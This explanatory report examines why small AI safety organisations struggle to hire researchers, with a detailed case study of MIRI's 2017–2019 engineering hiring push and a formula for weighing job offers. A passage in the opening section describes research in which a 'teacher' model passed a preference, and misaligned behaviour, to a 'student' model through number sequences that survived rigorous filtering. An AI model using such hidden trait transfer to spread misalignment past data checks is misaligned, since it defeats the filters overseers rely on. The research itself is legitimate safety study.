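# Hiring technical researchers at small AI safety organisations: why it is hard, and how candidates are screened, tried out, trained and trusted

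## The organisations, the roles and the shortage

AI alignment research is the effort to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, or to find out whether they do. Alignment researchers work in the safety teams of large AI companies, in university departments and in small independent organisations. A small organisation is a research group of up to about 30 staff, usually a non-profit, formed around one or a few senior researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which tried to expand its research team between 2017 and 2019, is an early example. Such organisations attract a great many applicants but still have posts that stay empty, sometimes for months, partly because of how the organisations are built and partly because of the nature of the work.

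Most small AI safety organisations depend on grants. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews what people in the field had published about hiring up to late April 2026. It estimates that probably well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It also cites a grantmaker's estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. An organisation that wants money for two more researchers therefore has to persuade a very small group of funders who are short of time.

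Accounts differ on whether small AI safety organisations pay competitively. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, an undated write-up of interviews with hiring managers at organisations of fewer than 50 people, reports that their salaries could not compete with those of big technology companies. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety technical research* says that smaller organisations and non-profits also pay competitive wages, but the one figure it gives, a median of $222,000 in 2020, is for software engineers across the San Francisco Bay Area. Both accounts may be true, because a non-profit salary can be high by ordinary standards and still be far below what an AI company would offer the same person.

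*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), which yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues wrote for MATS, a research training programme, describes the usual staffing pattern at small labs. Most exist to pursue the ideas of their founder, a researcher who wanted help with them. In organisations with fewer than about ten staff, the founders generally have the people skills to run things themselves. As organisations approach twenty staff, their leaders begin to want others to manage people and projects.

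A research lead proposes projects, sets direction and manages a team, while a contributor carries out the research. In experimental work, contributors are often software engineers. According to 80,000 Hours, leads program less than contributors and need more research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, scope them and drop bad ones without constant guidance. Theoretical work consists largely of theorems and mathematical frameworks for AI systems that do not exist yet. It offers fewer posts than experimental work, especially for contributors.

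### A working week

Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety work, interviewed ten researchers in about 2022. On experimental days, Alex Turner spent roughly six hours coding, an hour reading and an hour or two in conversation; on theory days he split his time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking. For each project, Ethan Perez took about a month to read, talk to people and settle on a question. He then spent one to six months writing code and running experiments, until something worked or he decided to change direction, and another month writing the paper. Several of the ten worked at AI companies or universities, and Nonlinear did not pick them at random, so their weeks are only a rough guide to work at a small organisation, though their complaints are still informative. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, enjoyed generating ideas but disliked having to choose which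 to pursue first. Ramana Kumar, at DeepMind, described drifting between options when none of them looked right.

AI agents have since taken over much of the coding, at least for some researchers. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, written in mid-2026, describes a workflow in which the researcher thinks of an experiment, gives an agent the background, and leaves it to run the whole experiment on a rented processor. The researcher then reads the agent's report, corrects it, and thinks about what to try next, often with several such loops going at once. Reviewing the agents' work now takes more of the researcher's time than any other task. This is one person's account of their own, mostly exploratory work, but if it is at all typical, a contributor who can write code but must be told which experiment to run has less to offer than in 2022.

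Engineers also build the tools that the research depends on. Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, was recruiting engineers for 2026 to run evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major AI companies. A related Apollo advertisement, *Full-stack Software Engineer* (2025), describes one tool that a new engineer might build in the first six months, which would use a language model to search the records of those evaluations for interesting fragments.

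Theoretical work moves more slowly and relies more on conversation. John Wentworth told Nonlinear that he worked through mathematics at a whiteboard while a colleague asked for clarifications and examples, and he guessed that this made him two to five times as productive. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) writes that a few hours of Wentworth's explanations gave her about a week of material. She began full-time alignment research in January 2026 with a solid background in computer science and software engineering, and had so far spent much more of the year studying than producing new ideas.

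### A task without an answer key

One project from a programme for newcomers at the AI company Anthropic shows why the work is hard to delegate. The project tested whether a language model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those sequences developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even when the data was rigorously filtered. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model, the underlying network before the extra training.

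A supervisor could check the code for this work but not compare the result with a known answer, because nobody knew the answer before the experiment. If a new researcher had chosen a teacher and a student with different base models, the student would have shown no interest in owls. The researcher would then have reported, after competent work, that traits do not pass from teacher to student through numbers. A positive result needs just as much suspicion, since a data leak or a faulty test could also produce one. Somebody has to think of the next pairing or filter to try and decide when the evidence is good enough to stop. If the new researcher cannot do that, the job goes back to the senior researcher who hired them to save time.

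### Many applicants, unfilled posts

Newcomers usually enter the field through a fellowship, a fixed-term programme, typically about three months long, in which they do research under a mentor. The autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS lasts ten weeks and provides a stipend of $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel.

Competition for these places is severe. Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026. The acceptance rates come from her own research, which she had not yet published. MATS accepts a somewhat larger share. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of the 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 cohort led to offers, or 5.7%. The discussion *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* puts the programme's acceptance rate at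 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% in 2025 counting only applicants who finished every stage. Each rate covers one programme, and a person may apply to several, so these rates understate the share of applicants who get a place somewhere.

Employers, meanwhile, struggle to fill posts. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders of organisations and people who work on recruitment. Hiring managers described hundreds of applications for single posts, and 670 for one special-projects role, but interviewees said positions still stayed open for months. Most of this concerned jobs outside research. For technical research, 80,000 Hours warns readers that jobs are hard to get "due to a shortage of managers", even though the field also has a strong need for researchers.

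The explanation to be tested is that there are many applicants but few people who need little supervision. If so, small organisations turn away able people because nobody has time to guide them, and more beginners would do little to fill their posts.

Żurek raises a second possibility, that suitable people do apply but the selectors fail to recognise them. Programmes with thousands of applicants can give each one very little time, and even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance. She also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which could mean either that too few applicants were good enough or that the programmes were looking for the wrong signs. The two explanations can both be partly true, but a shortage of good applicants calls for more senior people and better training, while a failure to recognise them calls for better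 selection.

An organisation can make two kinds of hiring error. A failed hire is someone whose work turns out to be worth less than the money and supervision they require and the disruption they cause. A missed hire is someone the organisation rejected who would have done the job well. The organisation sees the results of its failed hires but almost never learns about its missed ones, so experience will tend to make it more cautious about hiring.

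To reduce both errors, employers try to see candidates work. A work test is a task of a few hours that the organisation gives to many candidates and marks in the same way for all of them. The take-home exercise in Apollo Research's *We're hiring*, for instance, takes two to two and a half hours. A work trial is days to months of paid work with the team before any permanent offer. A fellowship can also serve as a trial, since a mentor watches the fellow work throughout.

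### Three types of researcher

Researchers have very different strengths, and an organisation may have too many applicants of one kind and too few of another. For the 2024 study, yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 to 120 minutes, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted technical talent into three types.

Connectors originate research directions. They link theory to experiment and use a worked-out view of the problem to choose what to work on. The study's examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, work through experiments quickly, learning from each one before going straight on to the next. Amplifiers have enough technical knowledge to be useful as researchers but do their best work as managers or communicators. According to the study, these types are a rough aid,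 and experienced researchers often fit none of them neatly.

Demand depended on the size and kind of the organisation:

| Where | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

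Small organisations had little use for another connector because the founder already filled that role, and the rest of the staff were there to pursue the founder's ideas. Many interviewees said they wanted something like fifty more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be connectors. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". So some of the surplus applicants wanted a role that small organisations had little need to fill.

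The types also differ in how easily an employer can recognise them. Iterators have nearly always proved themselves elsewhere, often as productive engineers or academics. For two people with equal time in academia, the study suggests comparing their number of papers or code contributions, allowing for quality. For two people with equal scores on a timed programming test, it suggests comparing how quickly they finished. Later evidence weakens the case for this second comparison, as MATS (2026) found across three cohorts that scores on the test predicted admission but not mentors' later ratings. Amplifiers have such varied backgrounds that it is hard to say exactly what to look for, though management experience is a strong sign.

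Connectors are the hardest to identify. They need a long time to absorb other people's models of the problem before they produce anything useful, so beginners have few results to show. Their judgement matures through repeated argument with other researchers, which doesn't appear on a CV. Many also hold theories about future AI systems that no present experiment can confirm or refute, so employers have little to check those theories against. A few interviewees thought that measures of general intelligence or programming tests would identify promising connectors, but more thought it took extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Those conversations take up the time of experts who have little to spare.

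The study is a limited guide to what the field needs. It reports a consensus but not how many interviewees held each view. One commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they want is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The authors conceded that they had deliberately said little about the needs of organisations not yet founded. Another commenter, from Anthropic's interpretability team, said managers were their most important hire. The authors saw no contradiction with their findings, because one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a team will need fewer managers than iterators.

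MATS had set out to test the claim that a lack of research leaders holds the field back. It found the claim somewhat true, mostly of mid-sized organisations, where people skills often mattered more than original ideas. The smallest organisations wanted iterators with some experience, but not necessarily a lot. These findings date from early 2024. When MATS interviewed employers again at the end of 2025, they still preferred iterators, but demand for amplifiers was growing, and most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

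BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, asked more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications what they needed. Their main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. They expected even engineers with no management duties to turn vague requirements into a working system in unfamiliar surroundings. Candidates did not need years of experience in AI safety if they had a strong record on similar projects elsewhere and had engaged seriously with the risks. BlueDot gives no breakdown by role and describes its profiles as composites. Its conclusion that the biggest barrier for capable newcomers is a lack of context deserves some caution, because it recommends its own free course as the remedy.

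The finding about independence is less likely to reflect self-interest, and it matches the wording of vacancies. In its *Senior Research Engineer* (2026) advertisement, the Center for AI Safety asks for someone to take full ownership of projects "from premise to publication" and to drive them "relatively autonomously", with input from an adviser.

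## MIRI's attempt to grow its research team, 2017 to 2019

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on Agent Foundations, a mathematical programme about reasoning systems that are part of the world they reason about. Only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed that work up, and the team stayed small. In 2017 MIRI's leaders started a second line of research that involved a lot of programming, and began what they called their biggest-ever hiring push. Late each year they told donors how many researchers they hoped to add and how many they had added. Their recruiter also publicly answered questions about a forecast he had missed, so the case is easier to follow than most.

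### Why MIRI wanted engineers

MIRI began the expansion by recruiting interns. Its 2017 advertisement, *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*, offered two to three months of paid work reproducing recent machine learning papers and building prototypes of alignment ideas. MIRI planned to try out many more people than it would keep, so it held interns to a lower standard than permanent staff. Applicants had to be able to work with minimal supervision and to accept pay below the market rate.

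By December 2017 MIRI had changed its mind about internships and pay. It added a note to the advertisement saying that it now mainly wanted highly skilled engineers to work full-time. MIRI (2017) said in that month's fundraising appeal that it would generally pay excellent candidates whatever salary they needed.

In the same appeal, MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. It had previously planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers and stop there. It expected hiring to be easier than before, though still not easy, because earlier recruits had to be productive researchers who could work very independently, whereas engineers could help implement experiments MIRI already wanted to run. The first engineers had already joined, including a former Google employee with a doctorate in mathematics and the former lead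 architect of a search start-up. According to a footnote on the budget, turnover among research staff had been higher in 2017, which left MIRI with fewer net additions than planned.

MIRI had enough money to carry out the plan. It expected the highest of the appeal's three targets, $1.25 million, to let it add people about twice as fast if hiring went better than expected, and donations passed that target before the end of the month. MIRI then spent about $3.5 million in 2018 instead of the $2.8 million it had predicted, using some of the extra money to widen its search for recruits. Yet in November 2018, almost halfway through the two years, MIRI (2018) reported that its research staff had grown by only two. It still had enough promising candidates to call ten "a doable (though ambitious) goal".

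That same month, MIRI made its fullest case to engineers in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, in which Nate Soares (2018), its executive director, explained why people who were not mathematicians could now help. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a procedure that gradually adjusts a very large number of values to reduce errors, and nobody fully understands the resulting systems. MIRI wanted to find different foundations for such systems, ones that people could understand from the start. The work involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions and building tools to repeat the tests quickly. The update gave few other details because MIRI had decided not to publish most of its results.

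Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together before the program can run, so engineers would get clear feedback on at least some of their work. Soares also wrote that MIRI used to require new researchers to match its research taste extremely closely, but could now relax this somewhat because it knew the research area better. Candidates needed the ability of a very good Google programmer, but did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

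If Soares was right, MIRI could now give any excellent engineer who cared about the problem work that had previously been hard to delegate. The next year of hiring gave some evidence about his claim.

### Ten engineers forecast, about five hired

Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer, began recruiting for MIRI in late 2017 and then joined its research staff. He had been the first employee of Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers. In a November 2019 question-and-answer session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he said he split his time about equally between technical work and recruitment or outreach. He did most of the technical interviews for engineering posts.

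In November 2018 Shlegeris said that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. A year later a forum user could find only two new hires and asked him what had gone wrong. Shlegeris put the number at around five, some of whom MIRI had not yet announced, and acknowledged that his estimate had been off by a factor of two.

MIRI came closer to meeting its overall goal. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it was "up eight research staff" since the end of 2017, and that a ninth, due in February 2020, would bring the research team to 20. That total includes one person on a six-month trial. If "up eight" is a net increase, any replacements for people who left would be additional hires, bringing the number hired to more than eight.

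| Made in | Goal or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | About ten research staff in two years, mostly engineers | Up eight, with a ninth due two months later |
| November 2018 | About ten engineers in one year | About five |
| December 2019 | About ten more research staff by the end of 2021 | MIRI scaled back the research in December 2020 |

MIRI's forecast was for ten new engineers in one year, while its goal was ten new researchers of any kind, including engineers, over two years. MIRI could therefore miss the forecast by half and still nearly meet the goal.

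Shlegeris, speaking for himself and not for MIRI, gave several reasons for the shortfall. Mainly, he had come to think MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability than he first believed, because in this work a small difference in competence made a large difference in output. The problems were abstract ones in computer science and software engineering, which he thought widened the gap between engineers.

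MIRI's tools further widened the gap between programmers. Its code relied on very general abstractions, which made programmers who understood them faster and more accurate, while those who had trouble learning them did worse than they would have done with plainer tools. An engineer who struggled with these abstractions could still be good at most software jobs. MIRI did not require candidates to know the tools already, and it hired some people who knew no Haskell. It needed people who could learn the tools, and that ability is harder to judge from a CV than experience with a particular language.

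MIRI's flat management structure also raised its hiring standards. Engineers made many of the decisions about what to work on and how to do it, so they needed to understand the whole project and how their part fitted in. Shlegeris had therefore become more selective about whether a person would do well in a self-directed setting. He thought it plausible that with more management capacity MIRI could have hired engineers who were great in many ways but lacked some of the strengths it required at the time.

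This is hard to reconcile with the appeal of December 2017, when MIRI expected engineers to be easier to find because they would not need a pure researcher's independence. Two years later its recruiter was turning engineers down partly because the work required much of that independence, which the internship advertisement had asked for all along. Soares may have been right that an engineer's hours could now produce research progress, but MIRI had too few managers for engineers who wanted direction.

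Timing explains part of the gap. MIRI liked to get to know people fairly well before making an offer, and Shlegeris increasingly thought it worth giving them an internship or a trial first, so someone who impressed him in the spring might not be counted as a hire until the following year. Some of the figures fit this, since more of the new staff joined in 2019 than in 2018. But such a delay should also produce a run of late hires, and MIRI changed direction in 2020 before anyone could see whether the run would continue.

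Shlegeris offered no measurements of engineers' output, and MIRI published too little of the work for outsiders to measure it themselves. Citing high standards is also convenient for a recruiter who has missed his forecast. His remark about management capacity is more persuasive because it puts some of the blame on MIRI.

Despite its high standards, MIRI did not always require long experience. Of the three most recent recruits it named in December 2019, one had worked at Google and OpenAI, one had worked at a data science start-up and then as an independent researcher, and one was finishing a first degree in mathematics.

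### Workshops as a recruiting method

MIRI found most of its recruits and trial candidates at a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. It ran them with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. The workshops began in February 2018 and ran about nine times a year, with about 15 participants each. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of talks, classes, discussions and walks, with games or a night hike in the evening, at a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, two hours' drive from Berkeley. MIRI charged nothing and paid for travel from anywhere in the world.

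The organisers looked for participants in communities whose style of thinking they thought suited the problem well, such as users of functional programming languages like Haskell. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who joined MIRI in late 2018, helped recruit through his contacts in the Haskell community. According to Soares, the workshops were open only to people Shlegeris thought were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. In practice he allowed exceptions, and at least one participant had a doctorate in economics and did no computer science.

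The workshops had some clear advantages over an interview for judging candidates. Several members of staff could watch a candidate think aloud about unfamiliar questions for days. In one session Shlegeris presented an argument about how soon computers might have enough power to simulate a human brain, or even the whole evolution of life, and asked the group what was wrong with it. Nobody can look up the answer to a question like that, and the replies show how a person handles an argument that is plausible but incomplete. For senior researchers, the four days provide some of the long conversation that MATS's interviewees later recommended for spotting people with original research ideas.

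The workshops were also expensive. At nine workshops a year with 15 people each, the first two years offered about 270 places, while MIRI's research team grew by eight or nine. Even if all the new researchers had come through a workshop, that would be about one addition for every 30 places, and the real yield was probably lower because MIRI also recruited in other ways. Besides the money spent on travel and lodging, the workshops took staff time. After about 16 months of working with MIRI, Kmett estimated that he had attended eight to ten of them, or more than a month in total. He went partly to learn how to talk about AI risk with the programmers he knew.

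The workshops were also meant to serve purposes other than hiring. CFAR's president, Anna Salamon, said the organisers hoped participants would go on to a variety of careers in AI safety, and MIRI reported that a good number had joined other organisations. Not everyone who came wanted a job. The workshops therefore look expensive if one counts only MIRI's own hires, but less so as a service to the whole field, though MIRI published no figures showing how much less.

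The Summer Fellows programme played a similar role for mathematicians. *Summer MIRI Updates* (MIRI, 2018) reported more than 170 applications for 30 places that year, compared with 50 for 20 places in 2017. MIRI also took six research interns for ten weeks and had a $150,000 grant to pay a few skilled people while they retrained for three to six months. It hired much more slowly for Agent Foundations, and generally chose people it already knew from online forums, visits and events such as the Summer Fellows programme.

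### One candidate's path through the process

One unsuccessful candidate, who applied in 2019, published a long account of his application in January 2020, and Shlegeris replied to it in detail. The candidate had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory (the study of abstract computing machines) and had done some programming. He applied after reading a post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply if they could imagine wanting to work at MIRI. The movement tries to use evidence to find the ways of doing the most good. The candidate did not consider himself part of it and had read only a little of MIRI's writing.

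He began with an online quiz from Triplebyte, which he found extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. The first was about his background and reasons for applying, and he made clear that he was not convinced AI posed a serious risk. The second covered computer science, programming and theory, and included a short exercise. He solved the exercise but got some other answers wrong.

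MIRI then invited him to a workshop and set him a programming project, with a limit of 14 hours over two days. MIRI paid him for all of it, at a rate that earned him more in two hours than a doctoral student in France earned in a day. Shlegeris explained that the rate was below what a contractor would charge in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the work was unusually difficult. The candidate did not understand why MIRI would book his trip before seeing the result. Shlegeris answered that he had thought the candidate was very likely to do well on the project, and that the candidate had done well.

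By the time of the workshop, the candidate's ability to program was not in much doubt. Most sessions had no direct connection with AI. In some, participants applied CFAR's techniques to a personal problem. One of his largest problems was that he needed a job, and the people teaching him might soon decide whether to give him one. In other sessions, called circles, participants tried to describe what they were feeling at that moment. He understood this as a request to be as honest as possible in front of his potential employers. Shlegeris thought that was a poor description of circling but was sorry it had come across that way. At the end, the organisers asked the candidate to fill in a feedback form while he still did not know whether he had the job.

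The setting also made him less open. In a session meant to find out how people think, Shlegeris asked the group to criticise the argument about computing power, and the candidate gave a short answer about simulating environments as well as brains. His real objection was that large programs do not work unless somebody has a precise plan for making them work. He kept it back because he doubted that he could explain it and suspected that it would not help his application. During a trip to the beach he told Shlegeris that it was hard to take part in a workshop and a job interview at the same time. Shlegeris agreed that this could be a problem but could not see what to do about it.

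A few days after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote to the candidate to say that MIRI did not want to go further with him for now. In his public reply, Shlegeris said his best guess before the workshop had been that the candidate knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit at MIRI straight away. He had thought the candidate worth a gamble because he was a smart and capable programmer, but the workshop persuaded him that his guess was right. The candidate answered that it would have helped to hear this guess before he travelled. He had assumed that MIRI might be looking for good programmers and would give them time to learn the rest.

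Shlegeris and the candidate agree on the order of events, though Shlegeris disputed several of the remarks in the account and the candidate admitted that his memory of five intense days was imperfect. This is one case, told by a person MIRI turned down, so it cannot show how most applicants fared. The recruiter had good evidence of the candidate's technical skill from a quiz, an interview and a two-day project, but rejected him on other grounds, which the recruiter had mostly identified before paying for the flight.

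MIRI may have been right to reject the candidate. He doubted the risk and went home without knowing what MIRI was trying to build or what he would have worked on, so he would have struggled in a team where engineers chose their own tasks. But MIRI may equally have missed a good hire. One reader who had attended an earlier CFAR workshop thought the candidate had understood the arguments rather well and that MIRI had lost out by rejecting him. Nobody can tell which is true, because MIRI never saw how he would have done after a few months of reading and guidance.

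### What became of the research

At the end of 2019 MIRI was still optimistic about the new directions and expected extra staff to speed up the work. Soares reported that progress was steady but slower than he had expected, and that he felt less confused each week. He was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own thinking, but hoped for more exciting results reasonably soon.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether they had done the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very advanced AI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported less concrete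 progress than expected and a search for new approaches.

The pandemic does not seem to have been the cause. MIRI moved much of its work to rural areas in March 2020, and a sizeable part of the research team found the new arrangement better. Researchers who lived and worked together reported shorter feedback cycles and quicker changes of course. The biggest change was the decision to move away from the research begun in 2017.

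Some of the staff on that research left MIRI, some tried to rescue parts of it and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's 2024 strategy update describes its research from 2017 to 2020 as "engineering-heavy". MIRI kept supporting the programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 it began to prioritise policy and public communication over research. In a comment on MIRI's fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025), an employee gave his personal view that an ambitious research push involving many people had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so he may have misremembered the years or meant a different project.

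### How much the hiring explains

The shortage of engineers is a weak explanation for the failure. The research team grew from 11 to 19 in two years, if eight is the net increase, and Soares did not name a lack of staff among the possible causes. If MIRI's leaders had thought the approach sound and the team too small, they could have carried on, because they had at least a year's spending in reserve and a plan to recruit ten more people. Instead, they gave up the approach as their main effort, which suggests that they had lost confidence in it.

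However, the new staff had little time to prove themselves. Most arrived in 2019, and the ninth arrived less than a year before MIRI announced the change. Newcomers to unusual and abstract work may need many months before they save their colleagues more time than they take up. With ten engineers in 2018, the leaders might have reached a verdict sooner, whether good or bad. Speed mattered to Soares, so slow hiring could have contributed to the outcome without being the main reason for it.

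Weak hires or poor guidance could also have contributed, and Soares's phrase "implementation failures on our part" is broad enough to cover either. MIRI kept most of the work private, so outsiders cannot compare what the engineers built with what the leaders wanted from them. The public record would look much the same if MIRI had carefully selected excellent people to work on a theory that could not succeed.

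MIRI had selected people for a narrow kind of work, and it lost some of them when that work stopped. It explained that they were leaving because it was moving away from lines of research that particularly suited them. A large company could have moved them to another team, but MIRI had few other projects that needed Haskell engineers.

MIRI's needs had also changed. After the programme ended, a member of staff said that its top priority by far was people with promising new ideas about alignment, who seemed to be rare. It also particularly wanted executives who could run a large project mostly by themselves, with little of Yudkowsky's time. MIRI now often pointed engineers towards Redwood Research, another alignment group, which was keener to hire them.

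## Deciding whether to hire: the cost of a wrong hire and of an empty post

MIRI's recruiter became pickier because he thought a slightly weaker engineer would get much less done. A higher standard prevents some failed hires, but it leaves posts empty for longer and turns away some people who would have done well. The right standard depends on how much a failed hire harms a small research group, and that depends a good deal on how soon anyone notices the failure.

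### How hires fail, and how soon it shows

Few employers have published accounts of failed hires, partly because they cannot discuss individual staff. One of the fullest accounts is GiveWell's *We can’t (simply) buy capacity* (2013), which describes the charity evaluator's trouble hiring research analysts. Their work, like AI safety research, was loosely defined and hard to judge. The chief executive of another research institute with a similar budget commented that the whole account matched their experience.

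The times in this table are rough estimates based on such accounts and on the nature of the work, since nobody seems to have measured them.

| How the hire fails | What colleagues see | When it becomes clear |
|---|---|---|
| Little output | Unfinished code, experiments or drafts | Weeks in engineering, months in research |
| Constant need of direction | A question after every result about what to do next | Weeks |
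| Confident but wrong results | Nothing unusual until somebody checks | Days with a careful check, a year or more without one |
| A research direction that does not bear on the problem | Steady, competent work | Eight months to several years |
| Conflict | Quarrels, low morale, resignations | Weeks to a year or more |
| Disclosure of confidential work | A leak, or nothing at all | At once, or never |

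Low output is easy to spot in an engineer building a familiar kind of tool. In research, several months without a result may only mean that the question was hard. The amount of code is also a weaker sign of progress now that AI agents can write so much of it.

A supervisor soon notices a new colleague who needs constant direction, because the supervisor's own work stops. GiveWell reported that some hires and trial hires had taken more time to train, evaluate and manage than they saved. It thought that putting less effort into early training would have led to many more such cases.

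Mistakes are harder to catch when people make them confidently. GiveWell had significant problems when it relied on new employees' work without checking it first, and it learned to check their work closely at the start. In AI safety, a researcher may wrongly report that a trait cannot pass between two models, even with clean code and a well-written paper. Colleagues may then drop a promising line of work or build on the error.

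*Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a 2022 online debate about why well-funded groups such as MIRI did not simply buy more research, raised the same difficulty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a participant, argued that money works well when an employer can easily measure the result. Otherwise somebody has to read the report, check its facts and listen to the argument for why it matters. Another participant suggested reviewing a random sample of the work and paying people by its quality. That would save senior staff some time, but a serious error in the unchecked part could still mislead the rest of the team.

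A mistaken research direction can go unnoticed even when everyone works hard and reports honestly. Conjecture, an alignment start-up, began in March 2022 with three founders and five employees. Its *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) concluded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Staff had spent months on an essay about language models that was popular but that experienced researchers did not find helpful. They also judged that a paper on the inner workings of neural networks had negligible practical use so far, and that they had spent too long polishing it.

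Conjecture was judging the whole organisation by a very demanding standard, and the retrospective does not blame any recent hire. But if the founders needed eight months to reach that view of their own plans, they could hardly have judged a newcomer's choice of problem in eight weeks. MIRI pursued its new research directions for about three years before it stopped treating them as its main effort. Employers can judge research sooner by asking for smaller experiments and quicker reports. After Conjecture did so, its interpretability team learned more in two months than in the previous six.

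Conflict may appear in the first week or only after a disagreement about credit, pay or research. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on …*, an 80,000 Hours post about effective altruism (EA) organisations with fewer than 30 staff, warns that one disgruntled current or former employee can demoralise a team and temporarily undo the work of several good hires. The post gives no case or measurement to support this, though GiveWell also found that in a single office every employee affected the morale of the others.

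Leaks are the least documented failure. There seems to be no published case of a recent hire leaking a small AI safety organisation's research, but an organisation might prefer not to publicise a leak, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that leaks are rare. Dismissing the person responsible would not make the information secret again. Conjecture made a policy on dangerous information binding on all its employees, and MIRI kept most of its results private, so both took the risk seriously.

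Sometimes a new hire is no longer the right fit because the employer's needs have changed. GiveWell often had to wait months for a recruit to become available, and by then its analysts might be doing quite different work. At Redwood Research, the alignment group to which MIRI later sent engineers, several people lost their jobs because the research direction changed, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023). The anonymous critics counted around ten departures from a research staff that had varied between six and 15 over two years. They do not say how many of the ten had done poor work, so the count is weak evidence of how often Redwood chose badly.

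The field also has no reliable failure rate for hires. 80,000 Hours says that even in well-run projects, a substantial fraction of hires don't stay long and are a net drain once the employer counts the cost of finding and managing them, but it gives no percentage. An organisation therefore has to estimate a candidate's chance of success from its own few past hires and whatever evidence it can collect about the candidate.

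### When an offer is worth making

Suppose an organisation is considering one candidate. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate succeeds, *B* the value of a success and *C* the cost of a failure. The average value of hiring the candidate is then

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

Let *W* be the value of turning the candidate down and continuing to search. *W* is positive if the search will probably bring a better candidate at little cost. It is negative if the organisation expects to lose more from the empty post than it gains from further searching. Hiring is the better choice when

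*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *W*,

or, after rearranging,

*p* > (*C* + *W*) / (*B* + *C*).

The numbers below are illustrative. One unit might stand for a month of work by a competent researcher.

| Value of success (*B*) | Cost of failure (*C*) | Value of continuing to search (*W*) | Hire if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 15 | −2 | 0.52 |

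In the first row, an organisation should hire a candidate whose chance of success is above one third, even if the candidate is more likely to fail than to succeed. In the second, a failure costs three times as much, so the chance of success must be at least 60%. In the third, the empty post costs two units and further searching brings no gain to offset that, so the required chance falls to 52%.

The cost of a wrong hire may depend mainly on how long the failure lasts. Suppose an unsuccessful researcher costs the organisation one unit a month in pay, supervision and disruption. If the employer recognises the problem early and the person leaves after five months, the failure costs five units. If the problem is a mistaken research direction that takes a year to recognise, and the person leaves three months after that, it costs 15. The second employer has to be much surer of a candidate before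 hiring, even though both would gain equally from a success.

Redwood's critics say a junior or mid-level research engineer there earns $150,000 to $250,000 a year. At those rates, five months of salary comes to roughly $60,000 to $100,000, and 15 months to roughly $190,000 to $310,000. These sums leave out the senior researchers' time, which may be worth more.

The rule also helps to answer a question from readers of surveys by 80,000 Hours, who asked why organisations that valued staff so highly hired slowly and turned away candidates who looked qualified. In the surveys, from 2017 and 2018, leaders of effective altruism organisations were asked what they would give up to keep a recent hire. The median answer was several hundred thousand dollars in donations for a junior employee and millions for a senior one.

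80,000 Hours conceded that the answers might be wrong, but offered another explanation, that the leaders were valuing people who had already come through selection and at least some training. Their answers are therefore some evidence of *B*, the value of a success, but much weaker evidence of the value of making an offer to a stranger. An organisation can be very pleased with its last recruit and still have no good reason to hire the next applicant. For example, if a success is worth 10, a failure is worth −15 and the chance of success is 60%, the offer is worth nothing on average.

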